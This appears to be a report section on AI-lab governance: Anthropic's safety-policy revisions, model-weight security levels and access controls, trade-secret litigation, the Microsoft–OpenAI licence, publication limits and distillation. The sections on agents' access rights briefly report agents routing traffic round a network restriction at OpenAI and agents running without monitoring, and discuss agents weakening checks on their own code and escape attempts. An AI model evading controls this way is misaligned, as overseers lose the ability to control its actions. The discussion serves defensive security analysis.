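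For biological weapons, by contrast, the policy had a threshold and the models were approaching it. In April, the upper threshold covered models that could "significantly help" teams such as moderately resourced groups with expert support. Anthropic conceded that, read very literally, this already included Mythos Preview and many other models, because they made such teams more productive in general. It said it had not meant this and would probably revise the wording, which it did on 26 May.

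Two weeks after that revision, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross the new threshold. It said this judgment was much less clear than for previous models, and it thought that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced groups if it had no safeguards. That finding comes close to satisfying the first half of the old definition. The second half required potential damage "far beyond" that of Covid-19, whereas the new definition requires only comparable damage. The revision thus lowered the damage needed to cross the threshold but raised the amount of help a model must give, so it is unclear which version Mythos 5 would have been more likely to cross.

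### Corrected guesses or a broken promise?

Several of the early rules were guesses that deserved correction. Anthropic set the autonomy threshold before it understood the danger, and it could never measure the sixfold buffer reliably. Keeping such rules would have used testers' time without making anyone safer, and staff might have lost respect for the rest of the policy. The company said from the start that it would revise the RSP regularly, and since 2024 it has published its reasons for most changes.

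This defence does not cover the pause promise. Anthropic dropped the promise because pausing alone might be ineffective or even harmful, not because dangerous models had turned out to be harmless. That argument was already available in 2023, when Anthropic had plenty of competitors. The main difference by February 2026 was that its models were nearing the thresholds. People who had relied on the promise to apply at that point had good reason to feel misled, even though the small print had allowed for a change.

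The promise still had some effect while it lasted. Anthropic considers the pressure the promise put on staff to finish safeguards one of the RSP's successes, and the company had ASL-3 protections in place for Claude Opus 4. The promise seems to have worked as a deadline when meeting it was manageable, but nobody will find out whether it would have held back a valuable model for months. Anthropic also had a respectable reason to withdraw a promise it no longer intended to honour, since doing so openly is better than abandoning it in secret.

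Anthropic's later conduct complicates the charge that it abandoned caution. On 30 November 2026, it announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the delay could last longer if progress by January was not satisfactory.

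He presented these steps as voluntary, but the RSP may have played some part. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy earlier that month. The delay did not severely test the company's resolve, because its shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement.

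Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but added that at other times it does not, and he considers even its best practice "woefully inadequate". Both descriptions can be true. A company that makes sacrifices when its leaders see fit is safer than one that never does, but outsiders cannot plan around those decisions as they could around a rule.

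### Telling learning from retreat

Outsiders cannot observe motives, but they can check whether the stated reason for an amendment concerns the danger itself. A test that every model passes, or an experiment showing that a threat is smaller than expected, is evidence that a rule was wrong, while a competitor's progress is evidence only that the rule has become harder to follow. By this standard, Anthropic appears to have learned something about the danger when it changed the autonomy threshold in 2024, and to have retreated when it changed its pause promise in 2026, though the retreat may have been justified.

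It would also help if the company published its assessment of the newest model under both the old wording and the new. If the result is the same, the timing of the amendment hardly matters. If the model passes only under the new wording, the company should have to defend that result publicly. Anthropic could have done this for Mythos 5 with little extra work, because it had already collected the evidence.

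Advance notice would make suspiciously timed changes less common. A company could tighten a rule immediately but wait 90 days before relaxing one, or apply the relaxed version only to models it had not started training. The May 2025 change to the security standard would then have come too late for Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic would have had to finish the work, delay the model or admit that it was making an exception. The delay would sometimes keep a bad rule in place for three months, which matters in a field that moves this fast, so the board and the trust might jointly waive it in an emergency.

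Finally, it matters whether anyone outside management gains power when management frees itself from a rule. Version 3.2 passes this test because it let the trust order reviews and reject reviewers. Anthropic's latest commitments do not pass it yet. Amodei has proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one, and Anthropic is going to try a 14-day wait. But version 3.4, which Anthropic still listed as its current policy on 2 December, contains no waiting period, so management can end the trial without asking the board or consulting the trust.

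## Protecting model weights inside the company

Anthropic could limit Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026 because the people it excluded had no copy of the weights. No board or safety committee can recall a stolen copy. As ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) explains, a thief can run a stolen model without some of the developer's safeguards and without any supervision.

### Why thieves and researchers want the same files

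Model weights contain the result of billions of dollars of work in a form that can be copied. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) contrasts them with research methods, which sit in code, documents, messages and people's heads. Weights are easier to protect because a company can keep them in a few guarded places. But someone who steals the weights gets a working model, whereas someone who learns a method still has to build one.

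An unreleased model may be the most tempting target for theft. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses an unreleased model, which it calls Model 2, "heavily" for coding and other internal work. A competitor can pay to use a released model but has no lawful way to use this one. For such reasons, attacksurfaceai argues in *Closing the AI Security Gap* that developers should commit to stronger security for internal models.

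Researchers need access to the weights to continue training, compare versions, test for dangerous abilities and study what happens inside the model. Most other employees only need to send the model requests, which doesn't require access to the files. A company can therefore treat using a model, experimenting on its internals and copying its weights as separate rights, and let very few people copy the weights. But weights have sometimes been stored on researchers' laptops, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The speaker expected developers to increasingly confine them to data centres.

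### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the American research institute RAND. They identified 38 distinct ways to attack weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could manage each, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from a co-author's security company. They then defined five levels by the attacker that a system should withstand:

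| Security level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies in their routine operations |
| 5 | The most capable state agencies in their highest-priority operations |

Even the top level does not guarantee protection. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 proposal for reaching that level, describes a system that "could plausibly thwart" such an operation.

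On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at level 3 or just below it (relayed in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper that neither fully met level 3.

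Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. That is a good reason to doubt the exact rating, because outsiders cannot see most of a company's controls. However, Anthropic had already conceded the main point in its August Risk Report. It said its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, and that its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or the most advanced state attacks. It added that no other frontier developer met that standard either.

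Developers may be unable to reach level 5 alone. According to Blockchain News, Anthropic has cited RAND's view that this level is "currently not possible" and will probably require government help. A later essay for IFP, an American think tank, by researchers who wrote the RAND report, proposes a national programme to reach it. Rosen also wants the government to share classified threat assessments with the companies.

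### Anthropic's controls

When Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 standard in May 2025, Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state. They included:

- two-person authorisation, under which nobody can get access to the weights without a second person's approval;
- allowlists that stop employees' computers from running software the company has not approved;
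- stricter procedures for changing important systems;
- limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights.

The limits on outgoing data rely on the weights being large. For example, a two-terabyte file would take about 27 minutes to leave over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, but more than 18 days at 10 megabits per second, which gives the company far longer to notice. Ordinary messages are small enough to get through at either speed. The limits cause little inconvenience until somebody has a legitimate reason to move a large file, such as setting up a new data centre, and needs an exception.

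Anthropic had narrowed the standard eight days before first applying it, to exclude sophisticated insiders. RAND's level 3 does cover insiders, so a company could meet Anthropic's standard without meeting level 3.

In early April 2026 Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the results. Fewer people and automated accounts now have standing access (access they can use at any time without asking) to the systems that hold weights. Anthropic's computing clusters block all outgoing traffic by default, and internal services must verify each other's identity before they communicate.

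The effort took a lot of staff time. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off model training, and paused most new product features. Teams could return to their old work only after meeting strict criteria, which most had done by early summer. If the engineers spent two months on the effort on average, they contributed 25 person-years of work, though not all of it went into protecting weights. Anthropic still released a new model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June.

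Anthropic has also been testing much stricter isolation. Its *Previous goals* describes a small prototype of how its main research work would run on isolated networks with only limited remote connections. The prototype was built partly to measure the loss of productivity. In May 2026 the company postponed the first phase from 15 May to 30 September to put people on more basic security improvements. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. Anthropic reported in its safety roadmap that by October it had built test environments and planned to run some models in isolation soon, but had done little on the physical security that such a system would need. The update gives no figure for lost productivity.

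In its security roadmap, Anthropic aims to complete most of a long list of improvements by 1 July 2027. The company also considers it plausible that its AI systems could fully automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. If both dates prove right, its model weights could become far more valuable several months before most of those improvements are in place.

Securing the weight files also does not prevent unauthorised use of the model. In April 2026 Anthropic depended on an outside tip to discover that a few contractors at its data-labelling vendors were using models outside their assigned work. The Next Web reports that they had this access for several weeks, including about two weeks with Mythos Preview. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took any weights.

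### OpenAI's need-to-know projects

OpenAI's best-known internal controls protect research ideas as much as weights. Under a policy the company called "information tenting", employees could learn about a sensitive project only if they belonged to it. For example, only designated staff could discuss o1, a model released in 2024, while OpenAI was developing it, according to Gülen (2025) in *OpenAI thinks it’s being watched*. Other employees had to keep quiet about it in shared offices or talk elsewhere, according to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*.

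By July 2025 OpenAI also kept its most sensitive technology on computers that never connected to the internet. Other systems could connect to outside networks only with explicit approval, and staff needed fingerprint scans to enter some areas. These details come from a Financial Times report based on unnamed sources, not from a policy that OpenAI published.

OpenAI reportedly sped up these changes after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model in January 2025. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) describes the allegation that DeepSeek had used distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Distillation requires only the other model's answers, which any customer can obtain. Fingerprint scanners and offline computers would not have prevented it, although they may protect OpenAI against spies and dishonest employees.

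Those dangers justify some secrecy. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that in October 2026, after an alleged attempt to bug OpenAI, researchers called for tighter limits on what AI companies' employees can access. If employees know about only one project, an eavesdropper learns less from them.

Some employees found OpenAI's first tents almost impossible to work with, because "you either had everything or nothing", as one person put it. OpenAI later relaxed the policy but kept projects separate. It also tightened its blocking of outside connections after the July 2026 incident. OpenAI found that agents had sent other requests through an internal server that was allowed to reach the internet only to download software. By November the company was training models without an internet connection.

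A policy of denying access by default is only as strict as its exceptions. Each exception is sensible when somebody grants it, but people can forget about it or fail to foresee how another user might exploit it. If every exception had an expiry date, somebody would have to reconsider whether the company still needed it.

### What the controls cost

Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports that isolating systems and restricting employees' access could slow model development. Each control does so differently:

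| Control | What it makes harder | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person authorisation | Theft by one employee or through one stolen account | Waiting, and the second person's time |
| Limits on outgoing data | Copying the weights out of the company | Planning and exceptions for large transfers |
| Isolated systems | Attacks from outside | Separate copies of tools and data, and slow movement between systems |
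| Need-to-know projects | Leaks through conversations and documents | Duplicated work and fewer people who can spot mistakes |

Two teams that cannot discuss their projects may build the same tool or repeat the same failed experiment without knowing it, which makes duplicated work hard to measure. A company can reduce the duplication by letting a few senior engineers see every project, but those engineers then become especially valuable targets for spies.

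The loss of reviewers is more serious for safety. If only the people who build a model know how it works, a safety researcher outside the project can't challenge their account of its risks. In Aghion and Tirole's model, need-to-know access lowers *E*, the probability that the overseer knows enough to decide. Managers gain real authority over the release, even though the safety committee keeps all its formal powers. There is no public evidence that OpenAI shut its safety staff out of o1, but restricting access to developers would have this effect.

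A company can withhold sensitive information from the public and still show it to reviewers. Anthropic removed sensitive passages from the public version of its 2025 pilot risk report but showed them to its internal stress-testing team, other technical employees and METR. It also asked the stress-testing team and METR whether the deletions were appropriate. Sharing the full text gets harder as a company grows, and in July 2026 Anthropic stopped promising to share complete Risk Reports with all staff who have regular clearance.

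A developer could apply the same principle to secret projects by including a safety reviewer from the start of each one. The reviewer would need access to the model as well as to documents about it, and the project's leader should not be able to remove them. This adds one person who might leak, but releasing a model whose risks only its builders have examined seems much worse.

### A hypothetical week of access requests

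Suppose a developer has 200 researchers who each make three requests a week for access to protected systems. Each request costs the researcher 20 minutes of waiting and interrupted work. The company loses

200 × 3 × 20 minutes = 12,000 minutes, or 200 hours a week.

That is the working time of five full-time employees. If a second person spends five minutes checking each of the 600 requests, the checks take another 50 hours.

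The company then creates pre-approved roles that cover 80% of requests. For example, a researcher who tests models for dangerous biology can use the relevant test systems without asking each time. Only 120 requests a week still need approval, so researchers lose 40 hours (120 × 20 minutes). The checks take 10 hours instead of 50. These figures leave out the time needed to define the roles and update them when people change jobs.

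The reform may even improve security for the requests that remain. Someone who has to approve 600 requests a week, almost all of them routine, will probably start approving them without checking. With only 120 unusual requests to review, the same person can pay more attention to each.

But the roles create new exposure. Suppose each approval used to open access for one hour. The requests that the roles now cover would have given each researcher an average of 2.4 hours of access a week (80% of three requests). A permanent role keeps access open for all 168 hours of the week, 70 times as long. A dishonest employee no longer has to give a reason for access, and someone who steals an employee's account can use that access at any hour. The roles also remove 480 requests a week from review, so the company loses a chance to notice that an employee has started asking for unusual things.

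The company can limit this exposure without bringing back all the delay. Access roles could work only during an employee's normal hours and expire after a month unless a manager renews them. They should let the employee run tests but not copy weights, which would always require a second person. Automatic logs could restore some of the lost warning signs if somebody reads them.

In 2026, Anthropic reduced standing access to systems that hold model weights. That makes sense for weights, because a single mistake could be irreversible. Pre-approved roles fit better where misuse of access would do limited harm that the company could undo.

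### Access rights for AI agents

The hypothetical counted only human researchers. By August 2026 Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code added to Anthropic's production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The company's security team had concluded by April that it was using agents on a scale that traditional methods of controlling and monitoring access were not built for.

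The volume of requests is one difficulty. If 1,000 agents each asked for access once an hour and a person took one minute to check each request, every hour would create nearly 17 hours of checking. The company would need 17 people doing nothing else or would have to let software approve most requests.

The company also has to decide whose access rights an AI agent should have. It is easiest to let an agent use the account of the employee who started it. The agent can then reach everything that employee can reach, even if its task is to fix one small fault, and the logs may not show which of them acted. A separate account for each agent, limited to its task and closed when the task ends, would avoid both problems but give the company many more accounts to track. Anthropic has decided to cut automated accounts with standing access, since an idle account is a risk whether it belongs to a person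 or a program.

Two-person authorisation needs rethinking as well. It works because a dishonest employee has to deceive or recruit somebody else, who would risk a job and perhaps prosecution by agreeing. An AI agent faces neither penalty. If one agent can approve another's request, an employee could control both the request and the approval, and two copies of the same model might share the same fault. For access to weights, the second approval should therefore come from a person who did not assign the task.

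Agents may also write the code that enforces the access rules. Anthropic uses software to review changes to its infrastructure code before they take effect. Automated review can keep pace with the agents, but an agent that could alter the reviewing software could weaken the check on its own work. A company needs to separate permission to change access controls from permission to work under them, as it would for human engineers.

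Because people can't approve every action, Anthropic is relying more on monitoring. By 1 January 2027 it wants central records of all its critical AI development, with AI searching them for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. It calls this "eyes on everything". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that in August monitoring did not yet cover all employees or all activity on sensitive clusters. Mowshowitz highlighted a case in the same report in which agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring or restrictions.

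Monitoring often detects a problem only after an agent has acted, which may be too late if the agent has copied weights. For tests and higher-risk training, Anthropic has built a tool that can block an escape attempt before the agent carries it out. Using such tools for all internal work would interrupt harmless tasks whenever they raised a false alarm. At the end of August, Anthropic was still building controls to stop its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

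## Sharing and defending research ideas

Unlike model weights, a research method can leave a company in an engineer's memory. If a developer spends months learning that a promising training technique fails on large models, an employee can pass on that result in one sentence, and a competitor who hears it can skip the experiments. Internal access controls limit how many employees have this kind of knowledge, but the people who do the research need it.

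A patent could protect a method for about 20 years, but the applicant must describe the invention well enough for other specialists to use it. Patent offices normally publish applications after 18 months. The owner would also find it hard to tell whether a competitor was using the method inside its own data centres. AI developers therefore rely heavily on secrecy. In its *Complaint* (2025) against a former engineer, xAI claimed trade-secret protection for "nearly all" of its developments, including model weights, training data, tuning methods and know-how.

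### What a trade-secret claim must prove

A company that sues under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act has to prove that:

- the information is valuable because competitors do not know it and cannot easily work it out;
- the company took reasonable steps to keep it secret;
- the defendant acquired, disclosed or used it improperly, for example through theft or a breach of confidentiality.

Two labs that discover the same idea independently may both lawfully use it. Reverse engineering, which means studying a product to work out how it functions, is also lawful.

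Misuse is particularly hard to prove in California, where state law voids most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Tishler (2026), a lawyer who writes about trade-secret cases, explains in *XAI V. OpenAI* that companies in many other places can argue that a former employee will inevitably use their secrets in a new job. California's courts reject this argument because it would turn a confidentiality agreement into a non-compete. They also hold that possessing a secret is not misuse, however likely later use seems.

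### xAI and Xuechen Li

Xuechen Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers and helped train its model Grok. According to xAI, he sold about $7 million of its stock in the summer of 2025. On 25 July, the day he received the last of the money, he allegedly renamed and compressed confidential files, copied them from his work laptop to personal storage, and deleted the logs. He resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI alleges that he admitted the theft in a handwritten document and in meetings, with his lawyer present. Li denies wrongdoing, according to The American Bazaar's *Judge dismisses Musk’s xAI lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

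xAI listed the steps it had taken to keep its secrets, as evidence that they were reasonable: background checks, security training, encrypted disks and an agreement that required departing staff to return or delete confidential material. These measures may satisfy a court, but none would stop an authorised employee from uploading files. Limits on outgoing data, like those Anthropic uses for model weights, would not have helped much either if the files were small.

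xAI sued Li on 28 August 2025, and Judge Rita Lin granted a temporary restraining order five days later. Under the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), Li had to hand over his devices and online accounts for up to 14 days so that examiners could find and delete xAI's material. The order also barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor, and from discussing the subject with OpenAI's staff, until xAI confirmed that the material was gone. OpenAI then withdrew its job offer.

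The order briefly kept an engineer away from a competitor, which a California employment contract cannot do. But the ban on working depended on files, and Li would still remember how xAI trained Grok after examiners had deleted every copy. The order also forbade him to use confidential information, but a court would find it hard to tell whether he was using a secret or general skill.

### xAI's case against OpenAI

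In September 2025, xAI also sued OpenAI. Eight engineers and executives had left xAI for OpenAI in quick succession. xAI alleged that two of them, Li and Jimmy Fraiture, had taken source code and other confidential material around the time they accepted their new jobs. Some of the eight had communicated with the same OpenAI recruiter over Signal, an encrypted messaging app. xAI claimed that OpenAI had encouraged the thefts. According to Beck Reed Riden, Tishler's law firm, xAI also claimed that OpenAI had used the information to speed up its own models.

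OpenAI replied in its *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) that xAI had not alleged that OpenAI itself acquired, used or knew about any secrets. Judge Lin, who also presided over this case, was inclined to agree. Law360's *Judge Skeptical Of XAI's Claims In OpenAI Trade Secrets Suit* quotes her describing one of xAI's arguments as "a hair's breadth away from imposing liability based on mere possession".

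On 24 February 2026 she dismissed the complaint but gave xAI three weeks to amend it. Even if true, the allegations described what employees had done before joining OpenAI, not what OpenAI had done. xAI had not alleged that OpenAI received the material, put it into its systems or made anyone's job conditional on supplying it. Tishler points out that the restraining order against Li also weakened xAI's case. It had kept him from starting work at OpenAI, so there was no reason to infer that OpenAI had used anything he took.

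xAI asked for a six-month pause to investigate. The judge refused because the company should have done this before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). In March xAI filed a new version, which presented OpenAI's questions about Li's past projects as an attempt to obtain secrets. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that Lin considered such questions a routine part of hiring. If they counted as encouraging theft, any employer who asked about a candidate's earlier work might be liable.

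Lin dismissed the case on 15 June without allowing xAI another attempt. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) adds that xAI had also failed to show that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed anything confidential. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit in July, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), and the court seems not to have ruled by early December. Li's case is separate, so this ruling did not settle whether he stole anything.

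The court never had to decide how xAI could prove that a stolen method had ended up inside a model. A company that obtains a better recipe for training data can use it without any visible sign, whereas one that obtains a competitor's customer list will probably start calling the customers, which the competitor can notice. The plaintiff needs access to the other company's systems to find evidence of use, but must allege specific facts about that use before getting access.

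Tishler suggests looking for unexpected jumps in capability, suspiciously similar features, or patent filings that reveal someone else's work. Jumps in capability are weak evidence in AI, because several developers often make similar advances within months of each other. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* suggests that proving use might have been harder for xAI than the problem that ended its case. Trade-secret law can therefore punish an employee who copies files, but it offers a developer little protection against a competitor that hires people for what they know.

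### Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology

Microsoft's investment in OpenAI came with a licence to its researchers' work, so Microsoft had no need to poach them. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* explains that if OpenAI's board had declared AGI before October 2025, Microsoft would have kept existing models but might have lost access to later ones. The contract also barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to develop AGI on its own. Microsoft was reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely based on one impressive model (Fortune, 2025).

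Microsoft (2025) announced new terms on 28 October 2025, the day OpenAI completed its restructuring. Microsoft (2026) announced another set on 27 April 2026:

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models and products | Microsoft may use them through 2032, including models built after AGI, with safety guardrails | Microsoft may use them through 2032 |
| Research methods | Microsoft may use them until experts verify AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
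| Exclusive licence | Yes, until AGI | No |
| Cloud services | OpenAI's API products only on Microsoft's Azure, except for US national security customers | Any cloud, though products normally launch first on Azure |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until experts verify AGI | The same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap |

An API, or application programming interface, lets other companies' software send requests to a model. Most businesses that build OpenAI's models into their own products do so through its API, so Azure's exclusive right to it was valuable.

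In the October agreement, research meant the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop models and systems, as well as models meant only for research or internal deployment. Model architecture, weights, the code that runs or fine-tunes a model, and data-centre technology did not count as research, so Microsoft's rights to them would outlast its rights to research. For example, if experts had verified AGI in 2028, Microsoft could have kept using the weights of OpenAI's released models for another four years without being entitled to know how OpenAI trained the next one. The agreement gave Microsoft no rights to OpenAI's consumer hardware.

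Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other companies. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone declared AGI, its models would have to stay within limits on computing power, though Microsoft described these limits as far above what leading models used at the time.

OpenAI would still declare AGI, but a panel of independent experts would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft's announcement did not specify who would choose the experts or what evidence they would see. OpenAI had publicly described AGI as a system that could do most economically valuable mental work at least as well as people. That description leaves much to judgment, and OpenAI had a financial reason to interpret it loosely, because verification would end its payments to Microsoft and Microsoft's right to its methods. In Grossman and Hart's terms, the contract could not specify in advance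 what AGI would look like, so the two companies took the residual decision away from OpenAI, which stood to gain from it.

### How the licence limited OpenAI's partners

The October agreement let OpenAI develop products with other companies, but any resulting API product had to run on Azure. This restriction affected OpenAI's deal with Amazon, which runs a competing cloud service and planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. On 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that the two companies would build a "Stateful Runtime Environment" for Amazon's customers.

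A stateful system keeps track of earlier work, whereas a stateless API treats each request separately. The distinction mattered because Microsoft's Azure remained the only cloud for stateless APIs, including requests that arose from the Amazon partnership, as OpenAI and Microsoft confirmed in a joint statement on the same day (OpenAI, 2026). They also confirmed that Microsoft's licence was still exclusive and that the process for determining AGI had not changed.

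OpenAI could therefore work with Amazon, but only on a product outside Microsoft's territory. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that Microsoft hinted it might dispute the deal but took no legal action. In March, OpenAI warned prospective investors that relying on Microsoft for money and computing power was a risk, according to The Standard's *OpenAI warns Microsoft ties pose risk ahead of potential IPO CNBC reports*.

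The April amendment removed most of these limits. OpenAI may now serve all its products on any cloud and license its technology to others. In exchange, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue, and a declaration of AGI can no longer end OpenAI's payments to Microsoft.

Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in effect, and The Decoder reported the same. This is clearly true of the payments, which now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". It is less clear for research methods, because Microsoft mentioned only models and products in April. The October deadline for research may still apply. If so, a panel might yet have to decide whether OpenAI has built AGI. Neither company seems to have announced any further change by early December.

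### Publication and non-competes at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind can restrict what its researchers publish without negotiating with another company. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with seven current and former scientists, that the lab had tightened its review of papers. According to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), which relays the report, "strategic" papers about generative AI faced a six-month embargo, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* describes a stricter review for papers that might interest competitors.

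One researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind almost all modern language models, in 2017. OpenAI built its GPT models on it, so Google's managers can reasonably say that openness helped create their strongest competitor. But publishing the design also let other researchers improve it for years, and Google benefited from those improvements.

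DeepMind said in its defence that the new process prevented wasted effort by telling researchers early what they could publish. According to the blogger Berkowitz, the company also pointed to the hundreds of papers it still published each year. This second defence does not address the complaint, because a company can withhold its most important papers and still publish hundreds of others. Some staff felt that DeepMind now put products ahead of the public good. They also had a personal reason to object, since researchers build their reputations on published work. The head of a European start-up argued in The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) that the rules would slow progress across the field.

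The reported effect on safety work is more worrying. One employee told the Financial Times that DeepMind had stopped a paper showing that Gemini was less capable or less safe than competing models. The employee said it had also stopped a paper about weaknesses in ChatGPT because it feared the paper would look hostile. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security flaws. If the employee was right, the review protected Google's reputation as well as its methods.

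In Britain, where much of DeepMind's staff works, the company can also delay departing employees from joining competitors. English courts enforce a non-compete if it goes no further than reasonably necessary to protect a legitimate business interest. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some DeepMind staff had non-competes of six months, or up to a year for senior researchers, and that Google kept paying them throughout. Former employees complained that a year was far too long in AI, because few companies would hire someone who could not start for that long. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind research director who had moved to Microsoft, publicly urged people not to sign such contracts. He had an interest in the matter, because Microsoft was competing for the same researchers.

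Google answered that its contracts were in line with market standards and that it used non-competes selectively to protect its legitimate interests. Unlike a trade-secret lawsuit, a non-compete keeps know-how away from competitors until much of it is out of date, but it also restricts people who have no intention of revealing anything.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, the technique OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using, gives a competitor much of the benefit of a method without revealing the method. The competitor sends a large set of questions and tasks to a stronger model, saves the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. Keeping the method secret cannot stop this, because the stronger model's owner sells the answers.

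Developers have responded partly through contracts. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' answers to build competing models. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* argues that a customer who accepts such terms and then extracts answers on a huge scale is not an ordinary reverse engineer. It is still unclear whether breaking the terms turns lawful reverse engineering into theft of a trade secret.

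The nearest precedent concerns a website for insurance quotes. The defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million quotes in four days. Anyone could request a single quote, but a US appeals court held in 2020 that taking so many with a bot could still be improper. An AI company could argue by analogy that one answer from its model is public but the model's overall behaviour is not. The analogy is imperfect because the bot was partly reconstructing the secret database behind the quotes, whereas a distilled model learns to imitate answers and may never reproduce the original's weights or methods.

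Even a strong legal claim is of little use against a customer who hides. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, few enough that a single account could look like a busy customer's.

Anthropic's response was therefore mostly technical. It used software to look for suspicious patterns across accounts, tightened identity checks and shared warning signs with other AI companies. It was also developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for ordinary customers. These aims conflict somewhat, because a clear, complete answer is useful both for training and to customers.

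Another defence is to hide the model's written reasoning, which is especially useful for training because it contains the steps as well as the result. OpenAI has withheld the full reasoning from users since it released o1 in 2024, and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. A distiller can still train a model on the final answers. These measures make copying slower and more expensive, but they can't prevent it while the model is on sale.

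### The cost to hiring, joint work and safety

The xAI ruling leaves American AI companies largely free to recruit from one another. Tishler told Ars Technica, in comments that Beck Reed Riden republished, that "hiring from a competitor is not the same as stealing trade secrets from one". A careful employer can tell recruits to bring no files and still benefit from their experience. But lawsuits are still frightening for individuals, who can lose a job offer long before any trial, as Li did.

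British non-competes hurt recruitment much more. They help DeepMind keep its staff, but a researcher with several offers has good reason to choose a contract without one. They also make a threat to resign less credible, and confidentiality terms can discourage staff from warning outsiders about a danger. A short, paid non-compete seems defensible for people who worked on a few sensitive projects that a company wants to protect, but a year for anyone senior seems excessive.

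A contract can both enable and restrict sharing, as Microsoft's licence did. Microsoft received methods that OpenAI would never have published, but for six months after the October agreement, Microsoft's exclusive rights limited what OpenAI could build with others. The non-exclusive version is better for collaboration, although every new partner that sees confidential methods increases the risk of a leak.

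Limits on publication do the most harm to shared safety research, because a safety method does more good when competitors adopt it too. Such methods are often hard to distinguish from ones that improve a product. In 2017, researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, jointly published a way to train AI systems from human feedback. They wanted AI to follow people's intentions, and the technique later helped turn language models into useful commercial assistants. A reviewer applying DeepMind's 2025 rules might well have classified the paper as strategic.

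A developer could reduce this problem by setting a short deadline for reviewing safety papers and publishing them unless somebody gives a specific reason for delay. Managers could remove details that would mainly help a competitor or an attacker, but an unflattering result should not count as a reason. Someone outside the product team should decide, because that team has the most to lose from a paper showing that its model is unsafe.

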